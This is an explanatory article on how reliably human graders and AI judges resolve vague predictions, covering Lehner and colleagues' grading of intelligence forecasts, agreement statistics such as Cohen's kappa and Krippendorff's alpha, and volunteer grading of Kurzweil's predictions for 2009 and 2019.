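# How reliably people and AI judges grade vague predictions

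## What grading a prediction involves

Grading a prediction means deciding whether the event it described happened. Forecasters call that decision a resolution. The person or computer model that makes it is a grader, and the grader's answer is a verdict. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives an example of an objectively resolvable question: whether Brent crude oil would pass $140 a barrel before May 2022. Anyone with a price chart can settle that. Its example of a poor question is "When will the United States collapse?" Two well-informed people could watch the same events and disagree about whether a collapse had happened.

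To measure a forecast's accuracy, researchers usually want a numerical probability and an event whose outcome can be clearly determined. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) observed in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that real forecasts often provide neither.

A futurist's track record is a tally of verdicts on their predictions, so a generous grader and a strict one can give the same person different records. Forecasting tournaments pay cash prizes based on such verdicts, which the organizer may decide at its sole discretion, as Metaculus does. Researchers also rank AI systems by how well they forecast. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 1,499 questions. The top two models' scores differed by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both scores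 were based on an automated grader's verdicts.

### Five steps from text to verdict

Grading a prediction has five steps: picking the claim out of the text, deciding what it means, finding the evidence, applying a threshold and recording a verdict. On a forecasting platform, the question's author does the first two before anyone forecasts. With a forecast from a magazine or an intelligence report, someone has to do all five after the forecast is made.

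In its forecast for 2006, Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis to subscribers, predicted that the crisis over Iran's nuclear program "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down", as quoted by Lehner and colleagues. They graded this document and 13 others, and their working papers show most of the steps in grading this claim.

**Picking out the claim.** *Reader Instructions*, the packet used by the study's readers, quotes Stratfor's full sentence: "this likely will result in a negotiated settlement, with Tehran eventually backing down". The sentence makes two predictions, since a settlement and a retreat could each happen without the other. The researchers wrote them separately as "There will be a negotiated settlement of the Iranian nuclear program crisis in 2006" and "Iran will back down over its nuclear program in 2006". They drew 17 such statements from three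 paragraphs of Stratfor's text. Intelligence reports are often this dense. *Assessing estimative accuracy* cites a 2007 US estimate whose key judgments covered when Iran had halted its weapons program, whether it had restarted it, and how much fissile material it had imported.

*Rules for Composing Event Statements* (2011) sets out the team's method. The team removes words of probability, keeps the author's own language even where it is obscure ("Leave it unclear"), and gives every statement a time span. The last rule gave the open-ended Stratfor prediction a deadline by changing "eventually" to "in 2006". Adding a deadline is a defensible choice for an annual forecast, but it turns out to matter.

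**Fixing the meaning.** A grader has to decide what a prediction's words mean, such as what would count as Iran "backing down". Lehner and colleagues point out that after a negotiated settlement, one could argue that Iran had backed down, that the other parties had, or that everyone had found terms they could call a success. The usual remedy is to write resolution criteria, the rules for what would count as the event happening. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract because they give forecasters a shared understanding of what they are predicting and how they will be scored, which forecasters accept by taking part.

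The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will Iran agree to limit uranium enrichment to 5% or less* is related to the Stratfor claim but clear. Under its criteria, a return to the 2015 nuclear deal, a new international agreement or a unilateral announcement by the Iranian government would count, but secret or unconfirmed agreements would not. Bosse and colleagues' set includes another related question, on whether international inspectors would physically enter the Fordow or Natanz enrichment plants at least once between October 15 and December 31, 2025.

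However, people who write forecasting documents argued vigorously to Lehner and colleagues that precise wording would keep them from expressing what they meant. "Backing down" conveys that a government accepted something worse than it had said it wanted, and no enrichment percentage conveys that. Bosse and colleagues, who use language models to write forecasting questions, accept some loss of meaning. Their instructions recommend replacing an event that is hard to define, such as war between China and Taiwan, with a proxy, such as one side firing more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. A grader can settle the missile question, but a forecaster can get it right and still be wrong about the war.

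The form that Lehner's team gave graders, *Group 1 Instructions for Establishing Ground Truth*, states the prediction only as "Iran backed down over its nuclear program in 2006", so each grader had to decide what that meant.

**Finding the evidence.** The form allowed up to eight hours of work for 37 statements, or about 13 minutes each. The public record for this one is good. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* describes how Iran received an offer of incentives in June 2006, and how the UN Security Council demanded in July that it suspend its enrichment work. Iran did not comply, and the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) records that the Council voted unanimously for sanctions on December 23. Iran's representative told the meeting that his country had not accepted an "unlawful demand".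 He also said that Iran had earlier suspended the work for two years, was ready to resume stricter inspections under the Additional Protocol, and would guarantee never to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

**Applying a threshold.** Graders usually have to turn evidence that varies in degree into a yes-or-no verdict, so they need a cutoff. Question writers can supply one. Good Judgment Open's *When will there next be a lethal confrontation between the national military* (2024), a platform question about Iran and the United States, defines "lethal" as at least one death across the two sides' forces. "Backed down" has no such definition. Iran did not back down in 2006 if the phrase means suspending enrichment, or if it means signing a settlement, since there was none to sign. A grader could answer yes only by counting an offer of concessions as backing down, and few graders would do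 that.

So "false" is a fairly safe verdict for 2006, mainly because of the deadline the researchers added. If they had left "eventually" in place, a grader could have pointed to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted restrictions on its enrichment program, and graders would then have disagreed about who had backed down.

Graders also need a second cutoff, for their own confidence. Lehner and colleagues gave their graders a five-point scale that ran from "true" through "not sure, but I tend to think the event occurred" and "I don't know" to "false". In the analysis, the researchers counted each hesitant answer as the definite answer it leaned toward. They had offered the hesitant options only to encourage graders to commit to an answer.

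**Recording the verdict.** The options on a grading form limit what anyone can learn from the verdicts later. In Lehner's study, graders who answered "I don't know" had to say whether the facts were unavailable or the forecast was too vague. When a question can't be resolved as yes or no, Metaculus labels it "Ambiguous" if reality is unclear and "Annulled" if reality is clear but the question is not. Until April 2023, it used one label for both. Questions with either label are not scored. More generally, annulment means declaring that a question has no valid verdict.

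Of Stratfor's 17 statements on Iran, 12 received a final grade of true or false. The study's results table gives only totals for each document, so it does not show whether "backed down" was among the 12.

### "Likely" is a separate problem

In Lehner's study, the graders who judged whether predicted events happened never saw the word "likely". That word affects how much credit or blame Stratfor deserves for a prediction, but not whether the event happened, such as Iran backing down. The researchers had other people read the original report and estimate, as a number, how probable its author considered each event, then averaged the estimates.

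In a 1983 experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom, cited by Lehner and colleagues, people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Professionals may agree more closely. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, found satisfactory consensus on "likely" and "probable" but not on "possible" or "might". However, the policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts did, so they may read an analyst's prediction as less probable than the analyst meant.

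The Brier score shows how the two kinds of vagueness combine. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Here is Stratfor's score under each end of the range for "likely" and each verdict on "backing down":

| "Likely" read as | Iran backed down | Iran did not back down |
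|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 0.8 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

Even if everyone agrees that Iran did not back down, Stratfor's score could be excellent or terrible, depending on how the grader reads one adverb. Replacing the adverb with "70%" would remove that ambiguity, but the score would still be either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on what the grader takes "backing down" to mean.

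Forecasters are poorly placed to say afterwards what probability they meant. Lehner and colleagues expect that, because of hindsight, a forecaster who wrote "fair chance" will remember meaning a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did.

The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule that lacks this property, in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would then do best by reporting 100%, which has an expected score of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for reporting 70%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 100% has 0.30. A rule that rewards honest probabilities in this way is called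 proper.

### AI judges and AI resolvers

An AI judge is a language model that grades predictions or open-ended answers, such as written explanations that another AI system gives in a test. It receives a claim and the material needed to judge it, interprets the claim, applies a threshold and records the result. An AI resolver is an AI judge that also searches for the evidence.

Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, built an AI resolver from language-model agents with internet access and used it in January 2026 on the 1,499 questions mentioned above. Unlike Stratfor's sentence, those questions had been screened for ambiguity. Other agents had written criteria for 14,073 candidate questions and rated each one on ambiguity, overall quality and whether an agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three were kept, and duplicates were removed. Most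 of the work of fixing each question's meaning was therefore done before the resolver started, so its accuracy is good evidence of how well it searches and reads but weak evidence of how a model would interpret "backing down".

### Three disagreements that look the same

When one grader marks a prediction true and another marks it false, the disagreement could have any of three causes.

A grader may get a prediction wrong because they lack the facts. Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under either of two executive orders before the end of 2025. The claim is clear and the answer is in a public database, but agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web, found no report of the additions, and gave the wrong verdict. More research fixes this kind of error. Occasionally, nobody can get the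 facts. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of the data needed for another question in the set, so it was right to annul that question.

One grader may also have misread a clear claim. For example, answering yes to the RAND enrichment question because of a leaked report about a secret deal would contradict the written criteria, even if the leak were accurate. Bosse and colleagues noticed a similar error in Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed their source. Such cases have a correct verdict, and Metaculus will re-resolve a question when it finds that it got the verdict wrong.

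The remaining possibility is that the claim has no single correct verdict, because more than one is defensible even when all the facts are known. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made primarily of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear how the bet should resolve, because the two had not settled what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant". More facts about what was on sale would not have answered those questions, so they needed an arbiter, who had to define the terms further. The arbiter's ruling could end the dispute without showing that the losing side had misunderstood the bet.

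One can tell these cases apart simply by giving both graders the same evidence and, if they still disagree, asking each to point to the words in the criteria that support their verdict. The first step should reveal missing facts, and the second should reveal a misreading. If the wording is vague, graders may still differ after both steps, as when two people have read the same UN record on Iran and have only the words "backed down" to point to. Lehner's form had boxes for missing facts and vagueness but not for misreading, which graders could hardly have reported because they don't know when they have misread a claim.

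## How agreement between graders is measured

The simplest measure is percent agreement, which is the number of predictions on which two graders gave the same verdict divided by the number that both graded. In Lehner's study of forecasting documents, it was 79%. That figure counts hesitant answers as definite ones and excludes every prediction that either grader felt unable to mark true or false.

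Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the statistician Martin Bland gives an example in which observer A answers "yes" to 20 of 100 items and "no" to the other 80. Observer B, whose answers are partly related to A's, matches A on 80 items. Observer C answers "no" every time and also matches A on 80.

### Cohen's kappa

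Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to separate these cases. It measures chance-corrected agreement between two graders:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the chance agreement, which is how often the graders would match if their verdicts were unrelated but each gave "true" and "false" at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. In Bland's example, kappa is 0.37 for A and B, and 0 for A and C.

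To work out kappa for Lehner's graders, one needs to know how often each of them said "true". The final verdicts in the study were 115 true and 72 false, or 61.5% true, so suppose that each grader used "true" at that rate. For 200 predictions, 79% agreement would then look like this:

| | Grader 2: true | Grader 2: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: true | 102 | 21 | 123 |
| Grader 1: false | 21 | 56 | 77 |
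| Total | 123 | 77 | 200 |

- Observed agreement is (102 + 56) / 200 = 0.79.
- By chance, both would say "true" 0.615 × 0.615 = 0.378 of the time, and both would say "false" 0.385 × 0.385 = 0.148 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.53.
- Kappa is (0.79 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526) = 0.56.

Chance would produce about 105 matches out of 200, and the graders achieved 53 of the 95 possible matches beyond that.

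The 61.5% only approximates how often each grader said "true", because some of the final verdicts come from a single grader and the two graders may have had different rates. Kappa doesn't depend much on this figure. It would be 0.58 if both graders said "true" half the time and 0.50 if they said it 70% of the time.

### When nearly every prediction is false

Kappa can be low even when graders agree on most predictions if one verdict is rare, which is common with bold predictions. Suppose two graders each mark 3 predictions out of 100 as true, but never the same ones. They agree on 94% of the predictions. Chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942, so kappa is −0.03, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

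This is the prevalence problem, and it occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes. They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. Splitting the 53 matches into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

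Kappa can be low because few of the predictions are true, even when the graders are accurate. Bland gives a formula for kappa in terms of the graders' accuracy and the share of items that are true. By that formula, two graders who are each right 88% of the time, and whose errors are independent, have a kappa of 0.58 when half the predictions are true but only 0.21 when 5% are. They agree on 79% of predictions in both cases.

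But the low kappa does reflect a real problem, which is that most of such a grader's "true" verdicts can be wrong when few predictions came true. If 5 predictions in 100 came true, the grader would correctly mark about 4.4 of them as true and wrongly mark about 11.4 of the others as true, so nearly three quarters of the "true" verdicts would be mistakes. Someone who wants to know which of a futurist's unlikely predictions came true has reason to worry about that, even though the grader marks 88% of the list correctly.

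Some researchers use statistics that are less sensitive to prevalence, such as PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) and Gwet's AC1. For two possible verdicts, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50%, so 79% agreement always gives 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.58. In the scenarios modelled in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa starts to give misleading results once the more common category exceeds about 60% of items, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement.

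In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) object to calculating chance agreement from the number of options on the form. Their objection is to S, an older statistic that equals PABAK when there are two options. Adding a third option that nobody used would raise S from 0.58 to 0.69, even though the verdicts stayed the same.

Studies of AI judges handle this problem differently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa for its human validation sets, which are deliberately lopsided. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kappa and percent agreement. The second approach is better, and printing the full table of counts is better still, because readers can compute any of these statistics from it.

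A gap between percent agreement and kappa doesn't by itself show that a dominant category lowered kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of this effect. But if the ratings were yes-or-no, an even split with the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

### More than two graders

Kappa in its original form needs exactly two graders who both grade everything. Grading projects often have a changing pool of volunteers, some of whom skip questions. Krippendorff's alpha handles this by counting disagreements instead of agreements:

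α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from all the graders' verdicts, regardless of item. As with kappa, a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.4. Their 20 labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two labels drawn at random from them differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095, which means that Meg and Owen do barely better than chance even though they agree 60% of the time.

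With more graders, alpha compares every pair of verdicts on an item and weights the pairs so that each verdict counts once. A missing verdict contributes no pairs, and an item with only one verdict is excluded.

For the 200 predictions in the table above, alpha is also 0.56. The two statistics differ when one grader is more generous than the other. Suppose two graders agree on 70 predictions out of 100. If each marks 50 predictions true, kappa is 0.40. If one marks 65 true and the other 35, kappa rises to 0.45, because graders whose rates differ this much would agree less often by chance. Alpha is 0.40 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious defect in kappa, since a systematic difference between graders is evidence that the grading is unreliable. They are right if the question is whether another grader would have given a futurist the same record.

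Alpha can also account for ordered scales, on which "true" versus "probably true" is a smaller disagreement than "true" versus "false". Each disagreement is then weighted by the squared distance between the two ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when all mismatches counted equally and 0.76 when they were weighted by distance, because most were only one step apart. Anyone reporting alpha therefore has to state which version they used.

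The middle option on Lehner's five-point form is "I don't know". An analyst who treats this answer as a midpoint assumes it lies halfway between "true" and "false". Treating it as a missing verdict is usually safer, since the grader may have meant that the forecast was too vague to grade.

Weighting kappa doesn't remove the prevalence problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings for one quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart. Weighted kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category.

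### Probabilities and five-point ratings

When graders give numbers, such as the probabilities that Lehner's readers inferred from words like "likely", researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between graders + leftover variance)

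Lehner and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.702 for three readers across 201 events. This means about 70% of the variation in the readers' numbers came from differences between the events, and the rest came from the readers. The ICC was 0.623 for 50 events that six readers assessed.

This version of the ICC counts a constant difference between graders as disagreement, while an ordinary correlation ignores it. That mattered here because one reader's probabilities averaged 0.711 and another's 0.619. The ICC is closely related to kappa and has a similar weakness. If all the events in a document seem about equally likely, the items vary little and the ICC will be low, even if the readers' numbers are close.

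Unlike the measures so far, the standard deviation can describe disagreement about a single prediction. It is the square root of Σ(x − mean)² / m, where x is each grader's rating and m is the number of graders. Suppose five people rate "Iran backed down" on a scale from 1 (false) to 5 (true), and answer 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. The mean is 2, the squared differences from the mean add up to 6, and the standard deviation is √(6/5), or about 1.1 points. On this scale, the standard deviation is 0 if everyone gives the same rating, about 1.4 if the ratings are spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the graders answer 1 and half answer 5.

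The standard deviation of ratings doesn't correct for chance agreement, and it can mislead readers about the graders' verdicts. Ratings of 2, 2, 4 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1, and so do ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 5. The first group is evenly split on whether the event happened, while most of the second group can't tell.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch introduced these labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977) to discuss two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

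Users of alpha tend to set higher thresholds. *Unjournal data update* (Reinstein, 2025) gives the usual thresholds as 0.667 for acceptable reliability and 0.8 for strong reliability. The post analyses expert evaluations of research papers, where alpha for the overall rating was 0.52. The estimate of 0.56 for Lehner's graders would be "moderate" on the other convention but unacceptable by these thresholds.

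The labels are even less reliable when samples are small. With 200 predictions and a kappa of 0.56, Bland's formula for the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.68, which covers parts of two of Landis and Koch's bands. Kappa also depends on prevalence, so the same graders could fall into a different band when grading a different futurist. An estimate of how many verdicts are likely to be wrong is more useful than these labels.

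### From agreement to accuracy

Percent agreement can answer that question, given some strong assumptions. Suppose every prediction has a correct verdict, each grader reaches it with the same probability p, and the graders' errors are independent. Two graders agree if both are right, which happens with probability p², or if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)². With only two possible verdicts, graders who are both wrong must give the same one. So agreement is

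A = p² + (1 − p)² = 2p² − 2p + 1

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.79, the square root of 0.58 is about 0.76, so p is 0.88. Lehner and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate that each of their graders was 88% accurate. The equation has a second solution, 12%, which comes from putting a minus sign before the root. Graders who were wrong 88% of the time would agree with each other just as often, so the calculation also assumes that graders are right more than half the time.

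Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Two graders may read the same misleading news story, or share a habit of reading vague claims generously. A more general formula shows what happens then. Whenever two graders disagree on a true-or-false question, exactly one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 21% of predictions therefore adds 10.5 percentage points to their average error rate. The only other errors are on predictions that both get wrong. If b is the share of such predictions,

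average accuracy = (1 + A) / 2 − b

Here is what 79% agreement implies for different values of b:

| Share of predictions both graders get wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.5% |
| 1.4% (independent errors) | 88% |
| 5% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 79.5% |
| 20% | 69.5% |

Shared errors always push accuracy below the 88% estimate. Agreement sets a ceiling on average accuracy, 89.5% here, but no useful floor.

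This can happen even if the graders have nothing in common, because some predictions are harder than others. Suppose two graders are always right on the easy half of a list and each right 70% of the time on the hard half, with independent errors on each prediction. Each will be right 85% of the time overall, and they will agree 79% of the time.

The assumption that both graders are equally accurate matters less when estimating their average accuracy. A perfect grader and one who is right 79% of the time would also agree on 79% of predictions, and their average accuracy would be 89.5%. But we can't tell from the formula which grader is perfect.

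If some predictions are indeterminate, with more than one defensible verdict, the formula counts honest differences of interpretation as mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the predictions are indeterminate and graders split evenly on them. Those predictions would account for 5 of the 21 percentage points of disagreement. Accuracy on the rest would be about 90%, and accuracy on the indeterminate ones would be undefined because they have no correct verdict.

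### Graders who agree and are wrong

Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Stability, which this reference calls repeatability, is whether one grader gives the same verdict when asked again. Reproducibility is whether independent graders give the same verdict.

Two graders can agree perfectly and be wrong on every prediction. Suppose they grade ten predictions of the form "Country X will not hold an election this year", but both overlook the word "not" and record "true" if the country held an election. Six countries did and four didn't, so both graders record the same six "true" and four "false" verdicts, all of them wrong. Agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. If they repeat the exercise a month later with the same misreading, repeatability is also 100%. When A is 1, the accuracy equation has two solutions, p = 1 and p = 0, and this example is the second.

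A grader can also give the same verdicts every time without agreeing with any other grader. For example, if one grader marks every prediction true and another marks every prediction false, both are perfectly consistent but they never agree.

Repeatability is easy to test in AI judges, but a highly repeatable judge can still be biased and inaccurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, asked models to pick the better of two answers, then repeated each comparison and swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability of the 16 judges tested this way, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet it favored one position, first or second, about 69% of the time, whereas a judge that ignored the order would choose each position half the time. On a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers, its kappa with the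 correct labels was 0.289.

Its verdicts were repeatable partly because Norman and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

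## How often human graders disagree

Most forecasting researchers avoid vague predictions or discard them before grading, so their results can't show how often people disagree about such predictions. Lehner and colleagues instead set out to include every unconditional forecast in the 14 documents they studied, however vague its wording.

### Forecasts in intelligence documents

Nine of the documents came from Stratfor and three from Jane's, a publisher of military and security analysis. The other two were the declassified key judgments of US National Intelligence Estimates, one on Iraq's stability and one on global terrorism. These estimates combine the views of several intelligence agencies. The 14 documents contained predictions of 237 events.

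Two or sometimes three graders researched each event independently. Some were experts on the subject and others were skilled at finding documents. They didn't know whether the original author had expected an event to happen, so they couldn't be generous or harsh to Stratfor. This removes one possible source of disagreement.

The graders' 79% agreement rate leaves out every event on which one of them answered "I don't know", and there may have been many. Lehner's team printed the verdicts on six events from the Iraq estimate:

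| Predicted event, 2007 to 2009 | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist Kurdish encroachment | Yes | Unknown |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence in Iraq | No | Unknown |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of stability in Iraq | Yes | Unknown |
| Syria gives safe haven to Iraqi Baathists | Yes | Yes |
| Syria does too little to stop foreign jihadists | Yes | Yes |
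| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | Yes | No |

Only the last three events count towards an agreement rate, and the graders agreed on two of them. If a verdict paired with "unknown" counted as a mismatch, they would have agreed on two out of six. Lehner's team chose these events to illustrate the method, so they may not be typical of the other 231.

The statement about jihadists shows that vague wording doesn't always cause disagreement. The original phrase was "less than adequate measures", and nobody had defined "adequate", but both graders said yes. If a government does very little, it falls short of almost any standard a grader might choose. Vague words cause disagreement mainly when the facts are close to the range of plausible thresholds.

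The team gave an event a final grade if one grader reached a verdict and no other contradicted it, or if a majority agreed. Even under this lenient rule, 50 of the 237 events (21%) received no grade. Nobody could decide some of these, and graders split on others, such as the one over Turkey, but the published totals don't separate the two groups. The other 187 events (79%) received a grade. The agreement rate is also 79%, but this is a coincidence, as the two figures measure different things.

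The share of events that received a grade also varied between documents. It was 89% (63 of 71) in the two National Intelligence Estimates and 75% (124 of 166) in the other 12 documents. Clearer writing may not explain the gap, since the Estimates contained phrases as vague as "major driver".

### Readers' estimates of "likely"

The readers who assigned numbers to words like "likely" all worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Three of them read all 14 documents, and three more read only the two National Intelligence Estimates.

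Their intraclass correlations, 0.70 for three readers and 0.62 for six, also leave out the hardest cases, because they cover only events for which every reader gave a number (201 of 237 events with three readers and 50 of 71 with six). Readers could decline to give a number, and those who had difficulty often saw more than one possible meaning in the statement.

The graders disagreed about the Turkey prediction, and so did the three readers, who put its probability at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The original estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate the safe haven", which tells readers what Turkey wanted, so they have to guess how likely the author thought Turkey was to succeed.

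Readers may also agree because they already hold similar views. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on a later study by Stastny and Lehner, notes that the probabilities readers inferred from intelligence reports correlated strongly with their own forecasts. Two readers with similar views about Iraq could therefore give similar numbers without learning much from the text.

Lehner's team had tested for a related problem, that readers who know what happened might adjust their reading to fit. For three Stratfor documents, the readers gave their numbers at the start of the forecast period. The average gap between those numbers and the outcomes was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for similar Stratfor documents that they read years later. If hindsight had improved the later readings, their gap should have been the smaller one. But this test can't rule out the influence of beliefs that readers held before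 the events.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. The book describes life in 2009 and 2019 in the present tense. Its predictions are hard to grade because they rely on words like "many", "most" and "routinely".

*Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Stuart Armstrong, 2013) reports how volunteers graded the 2009 predictions, which Armstrong divided into 172 statements. Armstrong recruited through the online forum LessWrong and a Reddit community interested in futurology. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, marking them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. One person graded all 172 and another graded only 10. The nine volunteers gave 531 verdicts in total, about three per statement.

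The graders had seven instructions, which Armstrong published in full:

1. Judge the predictions as of 2011, which gives Kurzweil two extra years, and assume they are about the United States unless they name another place.
2. Count a prediction as correct only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.
3. Decide what unclear terms mean, by asking how a reader in 1999 would have understood them.
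4. Don't give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement is ambiguous.
5. Grade only the statement in question, using its neighbors for context.
6. Don't penalize a prediction for being trivial.
7. Follow the random order.

The third instruction leaves the hardest part of the job to each grader's judgment. Armstrong called it "maybe the most important part" of the work but gave graders no shared definition of "routinely", so two careful people could follow the instruction and reach different verdicts. The second and sixth instructions can also conflict. "Computers will get faster" counts as true under the sixth, but it is hard to see how anyone in 1999 could have profited from believing what everyone else believed.

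Of the 531 verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and about 12% were "cannot decide". The person who graded every statement supplied almost a third of the verdicts, so Armstrong also calculated the results with the nine graders weighted equally, which changed them very little.

A second group of volunteers graded the same predictions through Youtopia, a website for volunteer work. They gave 204 verdicts, one for each of 171 statements plus 33 second opinions. One statement was missing from their list by accident. They were much harsher than the first group, with 30% of their verdicts true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil rated his own predictions far more favorably than either group did.

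The two groups graded almost exactly the same statements, so the 12-point gap has little to do with which predictions they saw. The gap also sets a minimum for how often they disagreed. If one group grades 42% of a list as true and another grades 30% as true, they must disagree on at least 12% of the list. They could disagree on far more, because statements that only the first group accepts are offset in the totals by statements that only the second group accepts.

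Some of the gap may come from differences in how the groups worked. The Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to grade and never received the fifth and seventh instructions. Not having the fifth could have made them harsher. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. A grader without the fifth instruction might have treated the second as part of the same failed prediction and marked both false.

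The second group was also small (Armstrong thought it had about five members), so one or two strict graders could have moved its total by several points. The two totals are better evidence that the choice of graders affects a futurist's score than of how large that effect usually is.

Armstrong didn't report how often two people gave the same verdict on the same statement. A commenter who looked at the raw data thought that the 33 pairs of Youtopia verdicts agreed fairly well and that the nine original volunteers seemed to disagree more, but called this only a first impression. The Youtopia pairs are weak evidence of independent agreement because volunteers entered second opinions in the next column, where they could probably see the first verdict.

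### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Seven years later, Armstrong (2020), in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, repeated the exercise with 105 statements and many more graders. Of 46 volunteers with valid email addresses, 34 returned verdicts and 24 graded the whole list. The 34 graders gave 3,078 verdicts, about 29 per statement, which makes this the best source on how a large group grades the same vague prediction.

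*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, told graders to use their "intuitive assessment" where Kurzweil's words were ambiguous. It also told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19, since the predictions were for 2019 and the grading took place in spring 2020. The pandemic had just made remote teaching and meetings normal, so a grader who forgot this instruction could have marked several false predictions as true.

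Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the verdicts on each statement, which ranged from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation averaged 0.97 across the 105 statements, where the maximum possible was 2. For the prediction that computers would be "largely invisible", it was 0.84, so graders disagreed slightly less than average.

The most disputed prediction was that computation would be everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Its grades had a standard deviation of 1.7. That is possible only if at least a fifth of the graders answered on the "true" side, at least a fifth answered on the "false" side, and more than half chose plain "true" or plain "false" over the weaker options. So most of the graders were confident, even though they disagreed. Armstrong suggested that they may have read "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" differently,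 or had different people in mind.

The prediction that electronic devices would have "fully replaced" rotating memories, such as hard disks, came next, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Armstrong thought that "fully" might have caused the split, but considered the prediction simply false. That seems right, because companies were still selling hard disks in 2019. If so, many of the graders who marked it true graded it wrongly, and the high standard deviation doesn't show that the prediction was indeterminate.

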